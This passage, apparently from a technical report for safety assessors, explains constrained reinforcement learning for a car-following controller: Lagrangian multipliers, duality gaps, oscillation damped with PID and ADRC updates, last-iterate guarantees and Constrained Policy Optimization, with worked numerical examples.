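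Their proof that this converges to a feasible policy assumes that some small change would always make an over-budget policy safer, so training can't get stuck at one. This is plausible for car-following, since dropping back usually helps, but it is hard to verify for a large network.

Tessler and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with four fixed weights, including zero, on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. No single weight suited every robot. At a weight of 0.1, the "half-cheetah" used 14% torque and earned no reward, while the swimming robot still used 33%. With the learned multiplier, all six robots used between 15% and 27%, and three were slightly over the limit.

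The learned multiplier also sharply reduced the reward in one case. A walking robot trained without a penalty already met the limit, at 24.6%, and earned a reward of 3,364. With the learned multiplier, it used 25.2% and earned 592.

### When a price can replace a limit

Training with a Lagrange multiplier works even though it relies on a penalty weight and no weight makes training pick the moderate car-following policy when tailgating earns a high reward. In that traffic, the relaxed policy scores 90 points with no unsafe steps, the moderate one 95 with 20, and the pushy one 150 with 200, so the moderate one is the best single policy under a budget of 25 unsafe steps.

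Choosing between policies at random can earn more reward than any single policy that meets the limit. If the car uses the pushy policy on one journey in eight, chosen at random, and the relaxed policy on the rest, its mean cost is exactly 25 and its mean reward is 97.5. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the relaxed and pushy policies tie at 90 points after the penalty, and the moderate one scores 89. Adding back $\lambda d = 7.5$ gives $L = 97.5$ for the best policies, and no other value of $\lambda$ gives a lower maximum. The duality gap is the difference between this value and the best feasible reward. It is zero here because the random mixture also earns 97.5. If the car had to stick to one of the three policies, the best feasible reward would be 95 and the gap would be 2.5.

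*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this in general for discounted totals. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, a policy class that includes every way of randomising actions, and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, some third policy has visit frequencies that are a weighted average of theirs. Reward and cost are both sums over these frequencies, so the third policy's reward and cost are the same weighted average of the other two policies' rewards and costs. The curve of best reward against budget is therefore concave, and its slope at $d$ is the correct multiplier. In the example, each extra unsafe step in the budget raises the best achievable reward by 0.3 points.

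There are several reasons to be more cautious than the optimistic reading of this theorem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes that reading, in which constrained training should be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the fairly simple search for the multiplier.

One is that a budget of zero never meets Slater's condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the strictest safety rules. The finite size of a real network is another problem. Let $\epsilon$ measure how closely the network can imitate any policy, as the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. Paternain and colleagues show that, for a single constraint, the loss in the optimal value is at most

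$$\big(B_R + \lambda_\epsilon B_C\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ bound the reward and cost of one step and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter problem. If both bounds are 1, $\lambda_\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 costs at most 1.5 points out of a possible 100. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is 75 points and almost useless.

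A large network does not necessarily make $\epsilon$ small. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A bell curve over accelerations cannot represent a policy of either braking firmly or speeding up, with nothing in between, however many weights the network has.

Their convergence result also assumes that a reinforcement learning algorithm nearly solves the problem at each value of the multiplier before the multiplier is updated. PPO-Lagrangian runs only one round of PPO between updates. In a small grid world with a safe bridge and an unsafe one, they found that solving the problem exactly at each multiplier value effectively closed the gap. Taking a single policy-gradient step per value closed it more slowly and only approximately.

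Even a zero duality gap doesn't guarantee that the final policy is feasible. The theorem is about the value of $L$, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the pushy policy, with 200 unsafe steps, maximises $L$ just as well as the relaxed one. Roy and colleagues note that the optimal policy for a constrained problem may have to be random. If an engineer removes the randomness before deployment, the resulting policy can be within the budget or over it.

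The result can fail when the traffic model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the designer knows only a range for the probabilities of moving between states and requires the constraint to hold for the worst case in that range. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value. Simulated traffic never matches real traffic exactly, so a careful developer would want a worst-case limit of this kind.

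### Several limits at once

A real car needs more than one budget, perhaps for short gaps, harsh braking and speeding. Each gets its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$L = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

Each multiplier follows the same update rule, using its own measured cost. The advantage over fixed weights grows quickly with the number of limits. Roy and colleagues at the video-game company Ubisoft trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They first tried seven fixed weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many of the weights worked. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343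 combinations did.

Direct behaviour specification instead uses only costs of 0 or 1 and states each budget as a share of steps, such as 0.025. A designer can choose this budget without running trials to learn the usual size of the cost, and an assessor can interpret it without knowing the episode length.

Several multipliers bring their own trouble. If the policy takes a long time to discover how to satisfy one limit, that multiplier keeps growing and the updates become enormous. Roy and colleagues therefore normalise the multipliers, using adjustable numbers $z_k$ and a constant $a_0$:

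$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the reward, so all the weights add up to 1. For a single limit, this has the same effect as dividing by $1+\lambda$. To test the normalisation, they imposed an impossible limit, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. Training without normalisation had collapsed before the switch, but with normalisation the multipliers and the critics' errors stayed bounded.

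With five limits at once, the character learned to obey all of them and ignored the task, much as a driving controller could obey its limits by staying parked. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While it fell short, they also set the weight on the ordinary reward to the larger of $\lambda_0$ and the multiplier for success. The character then met the limits and completed the task. However, each check during training used only ten episodes, which can hardly distinguish a success rate of 99% from one of 90%.

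Some implementations cap the multiplier. The *Lagrange Multiplier* reference page for the OmniSafe library lists an optional upper bound. A cap prevents runaway growth, but once $\lambda$ reaches it, training uses a fixed penalty and the cost can stay above the budget indefinitely. An assessor should ask whether there was a cap and whether the multiplier was at the cap when training stopped.

### Automatic updates against the best fixed price

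Lagrangian methods were widely used for years before anyone systematically checked how close an automatically set multiplier comes to the best fixed one. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues did this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four that involve steering a simple robot around hazards and four that involve running fast without breaking a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each, and plotted return against cost. They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task. The study used 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

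Return and cost generally fell as the multiplier rose, but at very different rates on different tasks, and results at a given multiplier varied widely between seeds. The multiplier that meets a given limit on one task is therefore a poor guide to the one needed on another, even though the study rescaled the gradients so that $\lambda = 1$ gave reward and cost equal influence on every task.

The standard update below is the rule from step 3, and the PID update is a variant that also responds directly to the latest excess. The counts are based on results averaged over ten seeds.

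| How λ was set | Mean cost over the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed value | 7 of 16 settings | 2 |
| Standard update | 4 of 16 settings | 7 |
| PID update | 7 of 16 settings | 6 |

In the one remaining setting, no method kept its mean cost within the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking can change with the cost limit, even within one task.

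The automatic methods look surprisingly good here, but the fixed multipliers were a weak baseline. Spoor and colleagues selected them from smoothed curves, and some gave costs far from the limit. On one task with a limit of 25, the supposedly optimal fixed multiplier gave a cost of 4.75. They ran the PID update with only one group of settings, so tuning might improve its results.

The spread between seeds matters more to an assessor than the ranking, because a car carries the network from only one run. For a simulated one-legged hopper with a limit of 25, the standard update averaged a cost of 24.5 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the runs follow a bell curve, nearly half of them broke the limit. Each run's cost is also an average over the last 5% of training. At 20,000 steps per round, that covers about 87 successive versions of the network, and their safety may differ.

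Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need to meet. How much return this loses depends on the slope of the curve of return against cost. For the hopper, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25 and much flatter from there to about 300. Under the standard update, a limit of 400 gave almost the same return as a limit of 25 (1,682.9 against 1,682.5), so a developer who had to meet the looser limit could have trained to the tighter one with almost no loss of return. Training to a limit below 25 would probably have reduced the return much more.

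## Why the multiplier oscillates and how it is damped

A Lagrange multiplier is a running total of how far cost has been above or below the budget, so it responds late. After many rounds over budget, the multiplier sets a high penalty for unsafe steps. The penalty stays high for a while after the cost has come down, which makes the policy more cautious than the budget requires. It then falls slowly, and by the time the policy starts following other vehicles too closely again, it is too low to prevent this. Cost and penalty can oscillate in this way throughout training, and the network installed in the car is the one that existed when training stopped, whatever point in the cycle that was.

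### A spring without friction

Stooke and colleagues explain the cycle with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. It treats training as continuous motion and the budget as a target to hit exactly. Let $x$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, $f(x)$ for the negative of the return and $g(x)$ for the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. The policy moves downhill on $f + \lambda g$, while the multiplier accumulates the excess at a rate $\alpha$:

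$$\dot x = -\nabla f(x) - \lambda \nabla g(x), \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\, g(x).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda\nabla^2 g.$$

A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and $A\dot x$ acts as friction. The damping matrix $A$ consists of second derivatives, so all the friction comes from curvature in the return and the cost. Platt and Barr showed that if $A$ is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the policy settles at a solution that meets the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way.

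The smallest possible example has no friction at all. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number $x$, the unsafe steps per episode, and earns one point for each. The problem is to maximise $x$ subject to $x \le d$. Both $f = -x$ and $g = x - d$ are straight lines, so $A = 0$ and the equation becomes

$$\ddot x = -\alpha\,(x - d).$$

This is an undamped oscillation with period $2\pi/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 63 time units at $\alpha = 0.01$. With a budget of 25, a starting cost of 35 and a starting price of 1, one cycle looks like this:

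| Time | Unsafe steps | Price λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1 | The price rises |
| 16 | 25 | 2 | The cost keeps falling |
| 31 | 15 | 1 | The price falls |
| 47 | 25 | 0 | The cost rises |
| 63 | 35 | 1 | The cycle repeats |

The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. At time 16 the cost is exactly on budget, but the multiplier is at its highest, so the cost keeps falling until it reaches 15. When the cost returns to budget at time 47, the multiplier is zero, and the cost rises above the budget because nothing penalizes it. If one time unit is a training round of 20,000 simulated steps, each cycle takes about 1.3 million steps.

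Curvature would damp the swing. If each extra unsafe step earned 0.05 points less than the one before, $A$ would equal 0.05 and the swing would halve about every 28 time units. But constrained driving problems don't guarantee any curvature, because return and cost are linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, as in the example. A neural network's weights are different coordinates, and in them $A$ can damp the swing in some directions and amplify it in others.

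Real training also moves in steps. If the policy and the multiplier both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time, each using the other's old value, every step multiplies the size of the swing by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2\alpha}$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the swing grows by 0.5% per step, or 37% per cycle. This calculation ignores the rule that $\lambda$ can't go below zero, which stops the growth and leaves the cost swinging between roughly 12 and 36. PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier first and then trains the policy using the new multiplier, and in this example that order keeps the swing at a constant size.

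### Adding friction through the multiplier

The remedy from Stooke and colleagues is to make the price depend on the current excess as well as the accumulated one. In the continuous version, this adds a term for how fast the excess is changing:

$$\dot\lambda = \alpha\, g(x) + \beta\, \dot g(x).$$

The damping matrix then gains the term $\beta\nabla g\nabla^{\top} g$, which is never negative. In the one-number example, the equation becomes $\ddot x + \beta\dot x + \alpha(x-d) = 0$, so $\beta$ is the friction. The oscillation first disappears at the critical value $\beta = 2\sqrt\alpha = 0.2$. At that value, a cost starting from 35 falls without undershooting the budget and is 0.4 steps over it after 50 time units. Raising $\beta$ further slows the decline, and at $\beta = 1$ the excess takes about 70 time units to halve.

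In control engineering, a cruise control that reacts only to accumulated error is called an integral controller, and the ordinary multiplier update is one too. The standard improvement is a PID controller, which adds together terms proportional to the present error, its integral and its derivative. Starting with $I = 0$ and a previous cost of zero, the rule from Stooke and colleagues does the following at each training round.

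1. Measure the mean cost $J_C$ and compute the excess, $\Delta = J_C - d$.
2. Compute the rise in cost since the last round, $\partial = \max(0,\ J_C - J_{C,\text{prev}})$.
3. Update the running total, $I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \Delta)$.
4. Set the price, $\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\Delta + K_I I + K_D\,\partial)$.
5. Store $J_C$ as the previous cost.

The derivative term responds only to rising cost, so it never slows a fall in cost. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to the ordinary update. The integral term is necessary because without it the multiplier would be zero whenever the cost was steady at the limit, and the policy would drift back over the limit.

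The table below applies the rule to the four measured costs from the earlier PPO-Lagrangian example, plus a fifth round in which the cost rises again. The gains are $K_P = 0.02$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.01$. (In practice the different prices would have led to different costs.)

| Round | Mean cost | Integral part | Proportional part | Derivative part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
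| 2 | 45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 28 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The integral part alone is still rising in round 3, when most of the excess has gone. The full PID multiplier falls from round 2 until the cost starts to rise, then jumps immediately. The derivative part is large in round 1 only because the previous cost is initially set to zero.

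Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in 2020 on the Safety Gym robot tasks. The ordinary update produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. When a four-legged robot had to reach buttons under a cost limit of 200, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as the spring equation predicts. Adding a proportional term damped the swings on that task at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

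A simpler-looking fix is to raise the integral gain. In the one-number example, quadrupling $\alpha$ halves the period and, for the same swing in the multiplier, also halves the swing in cost. Stooke and colleagues likewise found that larger values of $K_I$ gave faster, smaller oscillations, which eventually vanished, but the return fell too. At $K_I = 0.1$ the multiplier swung between extremes early in training, so some updates were based almost entirely on cost and others almost entirely on reward. With a moderate $K_I$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady, and the policy could keep learning the task in every round.

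Their main safety measure was the total excess cost over all of training. For a car trained in simulation, a smooth training run matters to an assessor mainly because it makes the final network depend less on chance. The mixed results from Spoor and colleagues show that PID control does not reliably achieve even this.

### Controllers since PID

PID gains that work on one task often fail on another, and two newer methods are designed to reduce the tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from industrial engineering. The method treats everything unknown about how the cost will change, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. A small running calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance, and the multiplier compensates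 for it. The method also replaces the fixed budget with a moving target $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and falls gradually to $d$. For a policy that starts at a steady cost of 60, with a budget of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1, the target after 20 time units would be about 39.

Written out in full, their rule is

$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + (k_d + \omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_p\int e\,dt - \ddot r,$$

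where $e$ is the cost minus the moving target, $k_p$ and $k_d$ are gains, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the observer adapts. The first three terms are a PID controller. So what ADRC adds in practice is the moving target and a way of choosing $\omega$ automatically from the observed costs. An experiment with a simulated racing car bears this out. The cost broke the limit during 84% of training with the ordinary update, 79% with PID and 33% with ADRC. Without the moving target, the ADRC figure rose to 65%.

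Zhang and colleagues also tested finished policies, and those results are more relevant to a car. On a simulated swimming robot, PPO with a PID multiplier had a mean cost of 22.4 and a violation rate of 28%. With ADRC, the mean cost was 16.8 and the violation rate 14%, for about the same reward. The improvement is clear, though some of it comes from the lower average cost. The rate is still one violation in seven, even with a method designed to prevent oscillation, and all of the tests were in simulation.

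Other researchers drop the running total altogether. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian flips between zero and its maximum as the cost crosses the budget. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this switch with a smooth response. At each round they compute the price afresh from the latest batch of episodes by minimising

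$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau} + \lambda\,(d - \bar c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are an episode's return and cost, $\bar c$ is the mean cost, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are settings. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the proportional gain.) Between its lower and upper limits, the resulting price is $\lambda = \beta(\bar c + m - d)$. Here $m$ is another average of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes that score well after the penalty. If every episode has the same cost, $m = \bar c$ and the price becomes positive once the cost passes $d/2$. With a budget of 25, the policy therefore starts paying at 12.5 unsafe steps, well before it breaks the limit.

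In tests on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, this method exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. Starting the penalty early explains only part of the improvement, because a simpler rule that also began penalizing at half the limit still exceeded it in 24.8% of updates. The multiplier varied far more from one update to the next than it did under PPO-Lagrangian. An assessor who took a steady multiplier as a sign of a well-controlled cost would therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

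The new method's formula gives the multiplier no memory, so it can't keep rising until the excess cost disappears. If $\beta = 0.1$, the default, and holding the cost steady requires a multiplier of 3, then with equal-cost episodes $3 = 0.1\,(2\bar c - 25)$. The cost settles at 27.5, permanently over the limit. A larger $\beta$ would shrink this error, but the convergence proof from Yu and colleagues requires the multiplier to respond weakly enough to changes in the policy, which favours a small $\beta$. The proof covers only tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. In their robot experiments the mean costs stayed under the limit, but a developer can't assume the same for a task with rewards on a different scale.

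### Several limits that pull together

A driving controller with separate limits on short gaps and on speeding has two multipliers, and slowing down reduces both kinds of violation. When both limits are broken, both multipliers rise, and together they correct the policy about twice as strongly as either would alone. Limits can also conflict. A minimum speed on a motorway and a minimum gap in heavy traffic push the policy in opposite directions, so the two corrections can cancel out while both multipliers keep rising.

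Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, found that this kind of coupling can make PID multipliers fail. They trained a simulated ball, car and drone to travel in a circle without crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. PPO with PID multipliers was so unstable that the trained policies did not reliably follow the circle, so they left it out of their later experiments. They had kept the multiplier settings of an earlier implementation, so the result shows that a given set of gains may not transfer to a task with coupled limits, though other gains might have worked. Their own method avoids the problem by solving a small optimisation over all the limits at every update.

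### A guarantee for the average of many policies

Most convergence theorems for primal-dual training tolerate the oscillation, because they say nothing about any single policy. The core of the argument takes two lines. The ordinary update never lowers the price by more than the shortfall requires, so $\lambda_{k+1} \ge \lambda_k + K(J_k - d)$, where $J_k$ is the cost of the policy in round $k$. Adding this up over $N$ rounds and rearranging gives

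$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_k \;\le\; d + \frac{\lambda_N - \lambda_0}{KN}.$$

If the multiplier starts at zero and is 0.6 after 1,000 rounds with $K = 0.01$, the average cost of all 1,000 policies is at most 25.06, however much their individual costs varied. In the one-number example, the cost swings between 15 and 35 forever, but its average over each cycle is exactly 25.

The inequality applies to a mixture policy, which stores every network produced during training and picks one at random for each journey. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice, so any one of the policies may break it badly. Developers normally deploy the last iterate, the single network left when training stops. If training on the one-number problem stopped at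 time 63, the car would exceed its budget by 40%, even though the theorem would still hold.

Some older theorems cover the final policy, but only in the limit of infinite training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that these theorems allow arbitrarily slow convergence, with any amount of overshoot along the way. They set out to prove how close the last policy is to the best feasible one after a finite number of updates.

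They give two methods. The first adds a bonus for randomness in the policy (entropy) and makes the multiplier leak slightly at every update. In the one-number example, if the multiplier follows $\dot\lambda = \alpha(x - d) - \mu\lambda$, the leak adds a friction term $\mu\dot x$ to the equation of motion, but the cost settles at $d + \mu/\alpha$ instead of at the budget $d$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.02$, the cost stays two unsafe steps over budget. A smaller leak brings the cost closer to the budget but also weakens the friction, so getting close to the budget takes many more updates.

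The second method, called optimistic, has the policy and the multiplier each respond to a forecast of the other. In its basic form, the multiplier's update uses twice the latest excess minus the previous one, which equals the latest excess plus its change since the previous round. Over many rounds these changes add up to the latest excess, so the method in effect adds a proportional term.

Lu and colleagues compare such results by the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to bring the errors in both return and cost below $\epsilon$. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

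| Method | Work needed | Effect of halving ε | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times the work | One constraint; episodes must be able to start in any state |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | A fixed amount of extra work | As above, and the hidden constant may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, nested loops | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times | Nearly solves a full learning problem at every price |
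| Lu and colleagues, single loop | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times | Tabular policies |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop with a well-trained first policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | Tabular policies |

All five rows assume tabular policies and give upper limits on the work, so actual training may go faster. The requirement about starting states is awkward for driving because some training episodes would have to begin in the middle of a near-collision. Removing this requirement is one of the main contributions from Lu and colleagues, who also allow several constraints. On a toy problem with a single state and two actions, an established primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs settled with no violation.

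None of this yet covers the networks that would drive a car. A tabular car-following policy with 100 levels each for speed, gap and closing rate would have a million states, and a second vehicle would multiply that many times over. Both groups extend their results to log-linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of fixed features. The rate in Lu and colleagues' analysis stays at $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ if the features keep the approximation error to the order of $\epsilon^4$. A deep network learns its own features, so these theorems don't apply to it. The comparison by Lu and colleagues also lists results for broader classes of policy, but some of them assume that every change to the weights alters the policy's behaviour, which isn't true even of log-linear policies.

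Where the theorems apply, they guarantee a cost within $\epsilon$ of the budget, so the cost may still be slightly over budget. Ding and colleagues note that a suitably tightened constraint removes the remaining violation in the last policy. A developer who needs a cost of at most 25 and can guarantee an error of at most 2 would train with a budget of 23.

### When switching is the answer

All these methods treat oscillation as a fault. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that in some constrained problems no fixed weighting of reward and cost produces the right policy, so a method that settles on one multiplier value fails on those problems. Ding and colleagues accept the underlying point, calling it a fallacy to fix the multiplier, even at its optimal value, and then treat what remains as an ordinary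 reinforcement learning problem.

The three car-following policies show why. At the optimal multiplier of 0.3, the pushy policy (200 unsafe steps) and the relaxed one (none) score equally, so the multiplier alone doesn't make the car use the pushy policy on exactly one journey in eight.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it after training. Suppose the car updates the multiplier after each journey with $K = 0.001$, starting from 0.29. The pushy policy scores highest at that value, so the car uses it and the multiplier rises by $0.001 \times (200 - 25) = 0.175$, to 0.465. The relaxed policy now scores highest. Each relaxed journey lowers the multiplier by 0.025, so after seven of them it is back at 0.29. The oscillation that spoils ordinary training has made the car follow the optimal plan, which is one pushy journey in eight,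 for an average cost of exactly 25.

Entropy offers another way to resolve the tie. Suppose each of the three policies is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. A multiplier of about 0.309 then gives 69% relaxed journeys, 21% moderate and 10% pushy, again with a mean cost of 25 and with a reward only slightly below the optimum. The proportions change smoothly with the multiplier, so training has a single point to settle on. This is why Lu and colleagues add entropy, and why their algorithm finishes by training a new policy from scratch at the final multiplier.

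Both solutions keep the average within budget, but in both the car tailgates for 20 seconds on at least one journey in ten, which a budget on the average allows. A multiplier that keeps updating on the road also changes what the assessor has to test. The car must measure its own constraint cost as it drives, and its behaviour depends on recent journeys and on what happens to the stored multiplier after a restart. Testing the network at one fixed multiplier value would miss these effects.

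### Evidence about the final network

For an ordinary frozen network, an assessor can use the developer's training records to check whether the final policy came from a settled run or from some point on a cycle. The assessor should ask for a separate plot of each training run, showing the unsmoothed cost and multiplier together for every round. Averaging runs can hide the oscillation, because runs that oscillate out of step average to a nearly flat line.

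Averaging checkpoints, the saved copies of the network, has the same effect. In the one-number example, five checkpoints spread evenly over a cycle could have costs of 35, 28, 17, 17 and 28. Their average is 25, yet three of the five are over budget. Published results often rely on such averages. For the circle tasks, Lim and Yoo average over the last five checkpoints of each run to reduce bias, and Yu and colleagues report summaries from the end of training for one of their two benchmarks. Such figures are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they don't show whether the single checkpoint installed in a car is within budget.

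The assessor also needs the stopping rule and evidence that the developer fixed it before the run. The rule "stop after 35 million steps" could end training at any point in the cycle. The rule "stop when the measured cost first drops below 25" would end training on the one-number problem at time 16, when the cost happens to be right but the multiplier is twice its proper value and the policy is still changing quickly. A better rule would require both the cost and the multiplier to stay within a narrow band for longer than one full cycle. The developer can measure the length of a cycle from the earlier part of the same curve.

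Even a flat curve comes from earlier policies, each measured on perhaps 20 episodes, so the assessor still needs a fresh test of the frozen final checkpoint. The test episodes should not have been used to choose that checkpoint, because a network picked for its low measured cost will usually look safer on those episodes than it is. The developer should report the cost of every episode as well as the mean.

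## Methods that limit each policy update

A Lagrangian method increases the penalty for unsafe steps only after a policy has exceeded the budget. An alternative is to predict the cost of each new policy before adopting it, and choose only among policies whose predicted cost is within budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first general algorithm of this kind for neural networks, CPO. Its theorem covers each policy that training produces, including the last one, whereas the usual primal-dual theorems cover only the average of those policies. An assessor could therefore apply the theorem directly to the network in the car, if the bound it gives is small enough to be useful.

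### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction starts from an exact identity. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $J_C$ is the discounted cost, $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage under the old policy, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in each state. Because $d^{\pi'}$ is unknown until the new policy has driven, CPO uses the old policy's distribution, $d^{\pi}$, which the latest batch of driving already provides. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, predictions of this kind have the right value and slope at the old policy, so they are accurate for small policy changes.

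If the new car-following policy brakes slightly later, the old data can be used to estimate how much risk that adds in the situations the old policy encountered, but not how much more often the new policy will end up just behind a braking lorry.

CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$. If a policy draws its accelerations from a bell curve of fixed width, this limit allows the centre of the curve to move by about 0.14 standard deviations in every state.

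### One update, step by step

A neural network makes even this restricted problem hard to solve exactly, so CPO replaces the return and the cost with straight-line approximations. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights. The update solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx \le \delta,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the return and the cost, $c$ is the current cost minus the budget, and $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights change. The most that one update can change the predicted cost is $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^{\top}H^{-1}b}$. Suppose that this is 5 and the budget is 25. CPO then has three cases:

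| Current cost | Predicted costs within reach | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 to 20 | Maximise reward and drop the cost constraint, since no allowed update could break it |
| 22 or 27 | Some above 25 and some below | Maximise reward among updates with a predicted cost of at most 25 |
| 40 | 35 to 45 | Ignore reward and reduce the cost as far as the trust region allows |

The last case is the recovery step, which CPO needs because approximation errors can produce an infeasible policy even when every earlier prediction was within the constraint limit.

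A network with two weights shows how the middle case works. Suppose the policy is exactly on budget, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g = (3, 4)$ and $b = (10, 0)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the longest allowed step is 0.141. The best step for reward alone is (0.085, 0.113), which raises the predicted return by 0.71 and the predicted cost by 0.85. CPO instead takes the step (0, 0.141), which raises the predicted return by 0.57 and leaves the predicted cost unchanged. The direction of this step is $H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$ with $\lambda = 0.3$, so CPO also uses a Lagrange multiplier. It recalculates the multiplier from each batch instead of keeping a running total, which can lag behind the cost.

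Because the straight-line approximations are slightly wrong, CPO then checks the proposed network against the batch. If the predicted cost or KL divergence is too high, CPO shortens the step by a fixed factor and checks again. This backtracking line search relies on data from the old policy, so it can't detect errors that arise because the new policy leads to different situations.

### The size of the guarantee

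For a policy that solves the original update exactly, before the straight-line approximations, Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The budget is $d$, the trust-region size is $\delta$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$. The term $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage over the old one.

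The extra term covers the error from using the old policy's states. A KL divergence of $\delta$ limits the average change in action probabilities to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The shares of time spent in different states can then shift by a total of at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that change. Each unit of shifted share changes the predicted cost per step by at most $\epsilon$, and adding up the discounted steps multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

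With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2}\,\epsilon \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon.$$

With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about 5,600 times $\epsilon$.

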